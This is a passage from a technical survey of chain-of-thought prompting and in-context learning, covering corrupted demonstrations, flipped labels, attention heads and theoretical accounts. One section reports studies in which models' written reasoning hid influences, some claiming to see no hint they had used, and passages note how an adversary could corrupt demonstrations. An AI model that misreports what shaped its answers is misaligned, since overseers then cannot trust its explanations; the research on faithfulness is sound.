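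*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the model learns how to reason from CoT demonstrations by giving it demonstrations whose reasoning made no sense. In one question, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The question is how many remain. A sound chain adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid chain works out that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The researchers rewrote all the demonstrations this way but kept the correct final answers.

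They also tried other kinds of damage, such as shuffling the parts of the chain, or replacing both the numbers and the story with those of some other problem. These are the results for text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems:

| Demonstrations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers without reasoning | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Reasoning in a jumbled order | 23.1 |
| Reasoning about a different problem | 11.0 |

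The invalid chains preserved 81% of the accuracy, or 73% of the improvement over plain demonstrations. Validity therefore mattered, adding nine points, but relevance and order added far more. When the model reached a right answer after invalid demonstrations, its own reasoning was almost always sound, unlike the reasoning it had been shown. The model solved 196 problems with only one of the two prompts, and 62 of these with the invalid one.

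Wang, Min and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly acquired its ability to reason in pretraining. On this view, the demonstrations serve as a format, showing the model that an answer should go step by step, stay on the subject and follow a sensible order. That is closer to task recognition than to task learning, and resembles the finding that random labels often do little harm in classification. Two further results fit this view. The original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, gained little from CoT demonstrations. Google had trained Flan-PaLM on chains of thought for the same tasks, and its performance hardly changed when the demonstrations were damaged in any of these ways.

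The condition with reasoning about a different problem is harder to interpret. Its demonstrations ended in the answer to the substituted problem, so the answer, like the reasoning, did not match the question. In 15 of 20 cases the researchers examined, the model wrote about something other than the query, often a stock subject such as cats and dogs, apparently because it had picked up the pattern of ignoring the question. The errors in the invalid chains did not lead to any particular wrong answer, but an adversary who tampers with reasoning steps would choose errors that do.

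The order of steps matters in training too. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that deleting, inserting or shuffling steps in the long correct solutions used for fine-tuning reduced accuracy far more than altering the content of individual steps did. When enough steps were deleted, the model was no better after fine-tuning than before.

### Which tasks gain from reasoning

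Wei and colleagues' modest result on CommonsenseQA turned out to be typical of tasks outside mathematics, logic and symbolic reasoning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 published comparisons between CoT and direct answers from 110 papers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, models averaged 56.8 with CoT and 56.1 without, even though CoT uses more computation.

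The researchers then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and got similar results. The largest gain on GSM8K was 66.9 points, while scores on common sense and reading comprehension questions hardly changed. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions with an equals sign in either their text or the model's output.

To find out why, they separated planning a solution, such as turning a story into equations, from carrying it out. CoT helped mostly with carrying out the solution, but a model did better when it wrote the equations and passed them to an ordinary solver program than when it worked them out in words.

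Sprague and colleagues also compared CoT demonstrations with zero-shot CoT and found that the two performed similarly. In 2022, by contrast, InstructGPT's accuracy on GSM8K was 8 points higher with CoT demonstrations than with zero-shot CoT.

### A scoring error, and what remained after correcting it

In published tests, CoT demonstrations sometimes still seemed to help newer models on GSM8K. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) traced much of that advantage to a scoring error. OpenCompass, a widely used testing program, took the last number in a model's output as its answer. Without demonstrations, the models often put their answer in a box, a standard mathematical notation, and OpenCompass marked a correct answer wrong whenever another number followed the box.

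Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box, and the zero-shot CoT scores rose sharply, overtaking every few-shot score. (Every prompt in the study, including the zero-shot ones, had an instruction to reason step by step.) That first comparison favours zero-shot because they corrected only the zero-shot results, but they used the corrected scoring in all the later tests.

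The experiments tested several ways of selecting eight demonstrations, including by similarity, diversity and the complexity of the reasoning. For strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series, few-shot accuracy was mostly equal to or lower than zero-shot accuracy. Where a selection method beat zero-shot prompting on GSM8K, it did so by around 0.2%. On MATH, a harder set of high-school competition problems, nearly all the methods did worse than zero-shot prompting.

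Consistent with the 2022 papers, CoT demonstrations significantly improved the results of older and weaker models: LLaMA2-7B, Qwen-7B and the small LLaMA3.2-1B. Because the scoring no longer penalised the format, Cheng and colleagues attribute these gains to better reasoning. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is newer than LLaMA2-7B but much smaller, did best without demonstrations, so size isn't the deciding factor. The researchers suggest that recent models have already seen many worked solutions in training, so demonstrations add little.

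They tested this by corrupting the demonstrations. Under the old scoring, replacing the question with "xxx" lowered accuracy a little, replacing the reasoning as well lowered it further, and replacing everything brought it back to the zero-shot level. Even the phrase "So the answer is" helped on its own, which makes sense if the model mainly learned from the demonstrations to present its answer in a form the scoring program could read. Under the corrected scoring, replacing half the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word didn't lower accuracy significantly in most cases. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced.

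Better demonstrations helped a little. Solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 or the larger Qwen2.5-Max generally worked better than the traditional eight demonstrations. In a few settings they also beat zero-shot prompting, such as when Qwen2.5-72B was given six of them on MATH.

Cheng and colleagues infer that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations, citing low attention scores on that part of the prompt. Their own error counts are evidence against taking this literally. LLaMA3.1-8B got almost exactly the same number of GSM8K problems wrong with eight demonstrations as without them, but only 91 problems were wrong in both cases. Another 92 were wrong only without demonstrations, and 91 only with them, so the demonstrations changed the outcome on 183 problems while barely changing the total.

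### Models that reason without being asked

The models in Cheng and colleagues' tests wrote chains because the prompt told them to, whereas a *reasoning model*, such as OpenAI's o3, does so without being told. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model by fine-tuning on thousands of example chains and then using reinforcement learning, followed by another round of each. Such a model has already learned a way of reasoning, and a CoT demonstration may pull it towards a worse one.

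Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, report that DeepSeek left demonstrations out of its evaluations because it feared they would lower the scores. The usual demonstrations may lower scores because they date from 2022 and are too crude for newer models. To test this, the researchers used long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 as demonstrations, picking the ones whose questions were most similar to each query. They tried five models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill series on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of hard science questions.

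All five models got worse on both tests. On AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the drop was 1–5% with one and 4–8% with three. The R1-Distill models got worse even though they had trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which were in the same style as the demonstrations.

Sometimes the model treated the query as the demonstrated problem because the wording was similar, and copied steps that didn't apply. In other cases it failed to carry over a method that would have worked. One query asked for ways to choose chairs from a row so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out choosing three consecutive chairs. The demonstration solved a problem about forbidden pairs by listing every pair, and a good solver would have listed triples instead. The model skipped the listing and copied the demonstration's rule,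 forbidding any two adjacent chairs, which is too strict for the query.

Wang, Liang and colleagues first tried letting the model reason with the demonstration present, then removing the demonstration before the final answer. This recovered some of the loss, but the model still did worse than with no demonstrations. Their fuller method asks the model to compare the two problems, write down what it can reuse from the demonstrated solution, and then solve the query without seeing that solution. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, went from 34.0% to 48.0% on AIME. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gained 2.7 points, which is less than one problem on a test of 30.

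These findings are hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' claim that strong models ignore demonstrations, since a model can't copy from text it ignores. The two studies used different models, and Wang, Liang and colleagues used harder tests, longer solutions and deliberately similar questions. Any of these differences might explain the conflict. Demonstrations can also hurt models that aren't reasoning models. *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on problems that change the rules of the everyday world, and demonstrations lowered scores for nearly all the models. A version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from a perfect score to between 88% and 98%, depending on the rules, while Google's older Gemma 2 dropped as low as 7% on one set.

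Newer models can still benefit from demonstrations when they can't reason first. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could keep track of a network of fruit names and say which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. The models had to reply with a single word, under a cap on reply length, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 plain demonstrations, and the stronger models generally gained substantially. This supports the view that the value of demonstrations depends on what the model could do without them.

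Demonstrations can either help or limit models straight out of pretraining. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one such model, describes reasoning scores as particularly sensitive to demonstrations. On MATH-500, a selection from MATH, longer demonstrated solutions generally raised accuracy. On harder problems, the developers left demonstrations out because they could limit how long the model reasoned. Instead, they drew many answers per problem and counted the problem as solved if any answer was right. This worked well for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base but much less well for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), however, found that each problem has a best length of reasoning, beyond which accuracy falls, and that DeepSeek-R1 can't adjust its own length to match.

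### Influences the reasoning doesn't mention

Wei and colleagues suggested that a chain of thought could show people how a model reached its answer, though they left open how fully it would do so. Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested this idea in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by giving models multiple-choice demonstrations in which the answer was always option A. The pattern swayed the models' answers to new questions, but their written reasoning did not mention it.

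When the answer to every demonstration is A, all the demonstrations can still be correct, because the options can be reordered to put the right one first. The resulting bias towards A looks like the majority-label bias that Zhao and colleagues measured in prompts without reasoning, and writing out the reasoning doesn't remove it. The bias might persist because the prompt affects both the reasoning and the answer that follows. The demonstrations can lead the model to argue for A, or to answer A whatever it has argued, and someone who reads only the reasoning can't directly see either influence.

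*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews later work in which researchers planted hints in the prompts of reasoning models. Some models wrote that they saw no hint, although their answers showed that they had used it. Reasoning models may still be more *faithful* than others, meaning that their written reasoning more closely matches what produced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models. That study used only one kind of hint, an opinion stated in the prompt, to test whether the model gives in to it. A stated opinion is easier to mention than a pattern across demonstrations, so the result may not carry over to prompts like Turpin and colleagues'.

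A model's stated reasoning can also mislead when nobody has manipulated the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in responses to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real basis for the answer. Models trained to reason contradicted themselves less often, but still did so.

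Some researchers think the hint tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Incomplete reasoning can still contain steps that the answer depends on. One way to check for this dependence is to alter the chain. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Claude models that cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. A chain that passes such a test may still omit why the model began reasoning that way, which is what a reader needs to know to tell whether an adversary arranged the demonstrations.

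## Demonstrations with wrong answers

The effect of wrong answers in demonstrations depends on the task, the model and the kind of error. Earlier results had suggested that models take very little from the answers in a prompt. Min and colleagues found that replacing the correct labels in plain demonstrations with random ones barely lowered performance, and CoT demonstrations with invalid reasoning later kept most of the benefit of sound ones. But further experiments showed that on tasks a model can't do without demonstrations, one wrong answer among eight can seriously lower performance.

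### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, the largest being GPT-3. They ran each model with the usual *direct* method of choosing an answer and with a *channel* method, which picks the label that makes the input most probable. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech, and 10 for multiple-choice tasks. They ran the two largest models on only six of the datasets. Each prompt normally had 16 demonstrations.

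Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with labels drawn at random from the allowed answers lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Most of the models still did better with randomly labeled demonstrations than with none.

With two allowed answers, about half of all random labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations with only wrong labels. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for in-context learning, kept 92% of the improvement from demonstrations on classification and all of it on multiple choice. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the improvement on multiple choice. Its classification performance fell by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

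### What the demonstrations convey besides the answers

If correct labels contribute so little, the benefit must come from something else. Min and colleagues removed three other features of the demonstrations, one at a time, and compared each result with the result for ordinary inputs with random labels.

| Change to the demonstrations | Feature removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs replaced with random sentences from news text | Typical inputs for the task | 3–16 points lower, except for MetaICL with the direct method |
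| Labels replaced with random English words | The set of allowed answers | 5–16 points lower with the direct method, 0–2 with the channel method |
| Only the inputs, or only the labels | The format of input followed by label | About as bad as no demonstrations, or worse |

The channel method probably loses little from random words because the model never has to produce the label. The format was surprisingly important. With the direct method, MetaICL kept 95% of the improvement on classification when the demonstrations were random sentences paired with random labels.

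Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly identify the task by showing the model what the inputs look like, which answers it may give and how to format them, while the model's knowledge of which answer goes with which input comes from pretraining. They expected in-context learning to fail on tasks whose rule the model had not learned in pretraining, but they didn't test this, because all their datasets were established language tasks. They also warned that the averages hid some larger effects, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a financial sentiment dataset.

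A demonstration can do harm even when its answer is correct, because the input matters too. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the sentiment of film reviews, for example by turning "I can say" into "I can't say", and updated the labels to match. Replacing ordinary demonstrations with these lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, sometimes to below the zero-shot level. The researchers suggest that a prompt full of negations leads the model to treat the sentiment of a review as reversed when it isn't.

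### Where correct labels matter

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, looked at 17 classification datasets individually. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between correct labels and entirely wrong ones. To measure the effect on each dataset, they varied the percentage of correct labels, $s$, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy, $y$:

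$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the *sensitivity*. It averaged 0.309 in Yoo and colleagues' setup, so each percentage point of labels made wrong lowered accuracy by about 0.31 points. Random labels on a two-answer task are about half wrong, which at this rate would lower accuracy by about 15 points, far more than the average drop of 2.6 that Min and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from the choice of method, because the channel method lowers sensitivity. The scores also differ, since Yoo and colleagues measured accuracy, while Min and colleagues scored classification with a measure that gives rare and common classes equal weight.

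A second measure, the *ground-truth label effect ratio* (GLER), gives the share of the improvement from demonstrations that disappears with random labels:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{random}}}{y_{\text{correct}} - y_{\text{zero-shot}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 85% with correctly labeled demonstrations, 75% with randomly labeled ones and 60% with none. The correctly labeled demonstrations add 25 points, and 10 of those disappear when the labels are random, so 40% of the improvement depends on the labels being right.

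Sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for hate speech. Low values can mislead because the models had trouble beating random guessing on the least sensitive tasks, and wrong labels can't do much harm to a model that is already guessing. High values can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, because swapping labels then changes which answer dominates the prompt, and this alone can shift predictions through majority-label bias. When Yoo and colleagues balanced the demonstration labels for several such datasets, sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for the larger GPT-NeoX. Calibration and a more detailed task description also reduced sensitivity, while adding demonstrations increased it.

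### Flipped and meaningless labels

Random labels contradict one another, so they don't support any particular rule, but flipped labels consistently support the opposite of the usual one. For example, every favourable review might be labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A team mostly from Google tested both flipped and meaningless labels in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), using 16 demonstrations per class. They scored the answers against the true labels, so on a two-answer task, a model that followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly would score 0%, and one that guessed would score 50%.

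The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% as the share of flipped labels in the demonstrations rose from none to all. With every label flipped, it followed the demonstrations over its prior knowledge most of the time. Small models hardly changed their answers. Even GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to the level of guessing, so the flipped labels cancelled out its prior knowledge but did not reverse its answers. Larger models went against the usual meanings of the labels more often, even though they presumably know those meanings better.

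For the meaningless labels, the researchers replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", which give no hint of the task, so the model has to infer the rule from the demonstrations. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM was at chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but well above it with 540 billion. The researchers also tried a task without language, in which the model had to classify lists of 16 numbers as above or below a hidden threshold. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models scored 19 percentage points above chance, and the smaller ones no more than 9.

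Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but it was less likely to follow flipped labels. With all labels flipped, it never scored below chance, while PaLM fell as low as 31%. Tuning on ordinary labels may have strengthened their usual meanings. Instruction tuning doesn't reliably prevent a model from following flipped labels, though, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and followed them readily.

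Later experiments make the effect of model size less clear. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave smaller open models up to eight flipped demonstrations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on film reviews with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, so it neither ignored the new rule nor adopted it. It might have adopted the rule with more demonstrations. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with as few as 1.2 billion weights could learn flipped labels on some tasks. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-weight model flipped its answers on a two-label task after CoT demonstrations with incorrect reasoning. On GSM8K, prior knowledge kept accuracy steady when there were few such demonstrations, but 40 of them halved it. Invalid reasoning may therefore have had only a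 mild effect in the earlier experiments because they used few demonstrations.

The most extreme results come from prompts that use only one label. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), six models scored at most 12% when all eight demonstrations had the same misleading label, compared with 51–86% when the labels were shuffled. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were misleading, and 0% when all eight were. A prompt with only one label never shows the model the other allowed answer, so these results may reflect an extreme case of majority-label bias more than the model learning a new rule.

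### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, set out to measure task recognition and task learning separately. A model that only recognises the task uses the inputs and the labels but not which label belongs to which input:

$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

Re-pairing the labels at random would not affect a model that only recognizes the task, so the researchers used random labels to isolate recognition. To isolate learning, they kept the pairing correct but replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers and removed any wording that hinted at the task. They assigned the numbers afresh for every prompt because even "0" turned out to have a slight negative association.

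They tested three model families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 datasets. With random labels, performance stayed roughly flat as the models or the number of demonstrations grew. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary numbers as labels, small models did poorly and gained little from extra demonstrations, while large models kept improving. Given 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT did as well with the numbers as with the real labels. Task learning was weaker on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

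This helps explain Min and colleagues' result. Most of their experiments used models with at most 13 billion weights and 16 demonstrations, conditions under which recognition accounts for most of the performance. Pan and colleagues found that the gap between correct and random labels widened with larger models and more demonstrations. The distinction also explains why GPT-3 could learn arbitrary numbers as labels but could not reverse its answers when labels were flipped, since a number has little prior meaning to overcome. The Google-led team likewise found that models learned "foo" and "bar" more easily than flipped labels.

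Some evidence suggests that the two abilities are distinct inside the network. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) links them to different attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens influence the current one. Recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels, while learning heads attend more to the query. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

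However, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that apparent learning could be a sophisticated kind of recognition. A model might associate "1" with favourable reviews and treat it as another word for "positive". That would fit the Bayesian account, in which demonstrations are evidence about which task, among those the model has already learned, the prompt contains.

### One wrong demonstration among several

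Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, chose two tasks that a model can solve only from the demonstrations. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model has to work out which. The researchers changed one demonstration to follow a different operator, as in the third line here:

```
8 ? 6 = 14
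3 ? 5 = 8
7 ? 2 = 5
9 ? 4 = 13
6 ? 3 =
```

Three demonstrations show addition, so the answer is 9. A model that follows the third demonstration subtracts and answers 3. In the other task, the model learns invented words for colours and objects, and one demonstration mistranslates the colour.

The tests used two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Without demonstrations, the models got 32–42% right on the operator task, near the 33% expected from guessing, and 3–8% right on the invented words. With four to eight correct demonstrations, they got 69–100% right on the operator task and 82–100% on the invented words.

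One wrong demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by up to 58 on the operator task. Accuracy fell even when seven correct demonstrations accompanied the wrong one. The drop also depended on the wrong demonstration's position, although every demonstration was equally informative. The models made these errors even though the prompts asked them to think step by step and the Qwen3 models ran in extended thinking mode.

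When the corruption turned a right answer on the operator task into a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing at random between the two wrong operators would give about half. The models were therefore applying the minority rule rather than just getting confused.

### Two groups of attention heads

To find out where this happens, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers (*linear probes*) to detect each operator in each layer's activity. With one corrupted demonstration, the probes detected both the correct and the wrong operator, most clearly in the early-to-middle layers. The researchers then used the *logit lens*, which converts a layer's activity into the next-token prediction it would produce. Clear predictions appeared only in the late layers. For one set of prompts with a corrupted demonstration,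 the correct operator had a probability of 0.39 and the wrong one 0.22 in the last layer shown, compared with 0.53 and 0 when no demonstration was corrupted.

The researchers suspected that some heads make the network vulnerable to the conflict early on and others resolve it badly later. To find the first group, they scored each head on each demonstration by multiplying how much attention the head paid to the demonstration by how much the head's output changed when they corrupted that demonstration. They called the high-scoring heads *Vulnerability Heads* and found them concentrated in the early-to-middle layers. The second group, *Susceptible Heads*, are those whose support for the correct operator over the wrong one drops most after the corruption. They are mostly in the late layers.

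Masking a head removes its contribution to the network. If these heads help cause the errors, masking them should improve accuracy on corrupted prompts, and it did in nearly every case:

| Model | Best gain from masking Vulnerability Heads | Best gain from masking Susceptible Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 2.0% |

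These are relative gains, so 11.1% on an accuracy of 60% would mean about 6.7 points. Each figure is the best result from masking five, eight or ten heads, and the number masked made a large difference. For Llama-3.2-3B, masking eight Vulnerability Heads gave the 11.1% gain, but masking five gave none. Masking random heads always lowered accuracy, which is good evidence that the chosen heads contribute to the errors. They can't be the whole cause, particularly in Qwen3-4B, where masking them improved accuracy only a little.

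The Susceptible Heads seem to have a fairly general role. In Qwen3-4B, 10 of the top 20 were the same for both tasks, compared with 4 of the top 20 Vulnerability Heads. Masking the Susceptible Heads found on the invented-word task improved accuracy on the operator task by an average of 3.8% across the models. Related work has identified *false induction heads*, which promote wrong answers copied from the demonstrations.

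### Why the findings are compatible

A wrong label does more harm when a model relies more on the demonstrations to learn the rule. The models that Min and colleagues tested could already largely judge sentiment or hate speech, and they needed the demonstrations mostly to identify the task. A favourable review labelled "negative" still shows that the task is to classify sentiment. In the operator task, the demonstrations are the only source of the rule, so a wrong answer is direct evidence for a different rule. Reliance also varies between models, since larger ones can learn more from the input-answer pairs, and it can grow with the number of demonstrations.

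A model can have a low zero-shot score without relying on demonstrations to learn the rule. In Krishna Kumar's tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% at recognising duplicate questions without demonstrations, 78.4% with correct demonstrations, and 71.6% when their labels were flipped. The model could apparently already compare questions, but without demonstrations it had failed to recognise that this was the task. On film reviews, it scored 90.4% without demonstrations, but its score was 45 points lower with flipped labels than with correct ones. The demonstrations evidently had considerable influence even on a task the model could already do.

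The model's reliance on demonstrations explains why a wrong one can do harm, but not why one wrong demonstration can outweigh seven correct ones. A model that weighted all eight equally and followed the majority would still answer correctly. The uneven attention of the Vulnerability Heads partly explains the failure, and it fits the finding that a wrong demonstration does more damage in some positions than in others. Jiao and colleagues measured this by corrupting each position in turn, but an adversary would need to corrupt only the most damaging one.

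## Two explanations tested on small models

A model can only be said to weigh eight demonstrations badly if there is a correct way to weigh them. Nobody can calculate the correct weighting for a model trained on web text, because nobody knows how common each task is in that text or whether a supposedly new task already appeared there. Researchers therefore also train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves. They know every task used to generate the data, so they can compute the best possible answer to any prompt and compare it with the model's.

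This work has produced two main explanations of in-context learning. In the Bayesian account, the model uses the demonstrations as evidence about which task they illustrate. In the gradient-descent account, the model's layers perform something like a short training run on the demonstrations while processing the prompt.

### Demonstrations as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that the parts of an ordinary document are related. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and a model predicts its later words better if it has inferred that the text is a biography. The researchers use the term *concept* for a hidden property like this that shapes a whole document.

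As a whole, the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was" is unlike anything in the training text, because no biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". But each line could come from a biography, and together the lines are good evidence for that concept, under which "Polish" is a likely next word.

Write $D$ for the whole prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\theta$ for a concept. A model that had fitted its training text perfectly would give $y$ the probability

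$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta, D) \; p(\theta \mid D), \qquad p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \; p(D \mid \theta)$$

The first factor in the sum is the probability of the answer if the concept is $\theta$. The second, the *posterior*, is the probability of that concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to how common the concept was in training (the *prior*) times how probable the prompt is under that concept (the *likelihood*). The best possible prediction equals this sum, so a network that predicts well approximates it, even if the network contains no list of concepts and never computes the sum explicitly.

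Suppose a model has to choose between the usual rule for labelling reviews and an unusual one, with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 for the unusual rule. Each demonstration is four times as likely under the unusual rule, so it multiplies the odds by four. After $n$ demonstrations the odds are $4^n / 1000$.

| Demonstrations | Odds for the unusual rule | Probability of the unusual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
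| 3 | 0.064 | 6% |
| 5 | 1.024 | 51% |
| 8 | 65.5 | 98% |

Every demonstration is equally strong evidence, yet the first three barely change the answer and the next five reverse it. A low prior gives less protection than one might expect. If the unusual rule were ten times rarer, two more demonstrations would more than make up for it. (Researchers have used the same arithmetic to model how harmful answers become likelier in very long prompts.)

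Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction becomes the best possible one as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the right concept was among those in training and is distinct enough from the others. It is distinct enough if the evidence in each demonstration outweighs the confusion from the unnatural jump to the next one. Longer demonstrations contain more evidence per jump, so they should help. The evidence comes from the inputs as well as the answers, which fits Min and colleagues' results with random labels.

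### Five concepts and a made-up language

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues built a dataset called GINC. It has five concepts, each a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The concept determines how likely each move is. They generated 1,000 documents from these concepts, about 10 million tokens. They trained small *transformers*, the type of network behind most large language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads a text one token at a time. Then they tested the models on prompts with up to 64 demonstrations.

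Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the demonstrations. Demonstrations helped when the training data had several concepts to tell apart, but not when a model was trained on a single concept or on random sequences that contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

GINC also reproduced three oddities of large models:

- Larger transformers did better. With the smallest vocabulary, accuracy was 60.2% with 4 layers, 81.2% with 12 and 84.7% with 16. Xie and colleagues point out that the last two models were equally good at predicting ordinary GINC text, so size seemed to help in-context learning in its own right. But the margins of error on those two figures overlap, and with the largest vocabulary the 16-layer model did no better than the 12-layer one.
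- Order mattered. Rearranging the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, as Lu and colleagues had found in real models.
- In a version of GINC with more predictable text, a few demonstrations were worse than none, and accuracy recovered as more were added. GPT-3 had shown the same dip on LAMBADA.

The theory doesn't explain all of these results, because it describes a perfectly fitted model and doesn't address its size. In-context learning evidently doesn't require a transformer, since the LSTMs beat the transformers at every vocabulary size, reaching 95.8% accuracy with the smallest. The LSTMs may have done better because they resemble hidden Markov models more closely.

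The last test used prompts from five concepts that had not appeared in training, and in-context learning failed. If large models worked the same way, demonstrations could only select tasks they had already learned.

### Functions the model has never seen

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got the opposite result on a numerical task. They trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on prompts of the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \ldots$, where each $x_i$ is a list of 20 numbers and $f$ multiplies each number by its own coefficient and adds the results. They drew new coefficients at random for every prompt, so the model had to infer them from the demonstrations.

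The best method for this problem is *least squares*, which finds the coefficients that minimise the squared error on the demonstrations. Twenty demonstrations are enough to determine the 20 unknown coefficients exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, compared with about 1 for always answering zero.

The model hadn't memorised the answers. It saw 32 million sets of coefficients in training, but even the closest of these to a new test function would give an error of around 0.2. It did about as well when trained on only 10,000 sets, where the closest would give an error of 0.5. Other transformers learned more complicated functions, including decision trees, where they beat the standard methods Garg and colleagues compared them with. These networks seemed to contain a method for fitting functions, and the obvious candidate was gradient descent, which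 people use to train networks.

### One step of gradient descent

*Gradient descent* calculates how each of a model's weights affects its error on some examples, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can produce the same prediction as a model updated by one such step.

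Suppose the prompt has $N$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to predict $y$ as $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a list of coefficients. The average squared error, halved for convenience, is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (w \cdot x_i - y_i)^2$$

and its gradient is $\frac{1}{N} \sum_i (w \cdot x_i - y_i)\, x_i$. Start with all coefficients at zero and take one step of size $\eta$ against the gradient. The new coefficients are

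$$w_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \, x_i$$

and the prediction for the query $x$ is

$$w_1 \cdot x = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i \, (x_i \cdot x)$$

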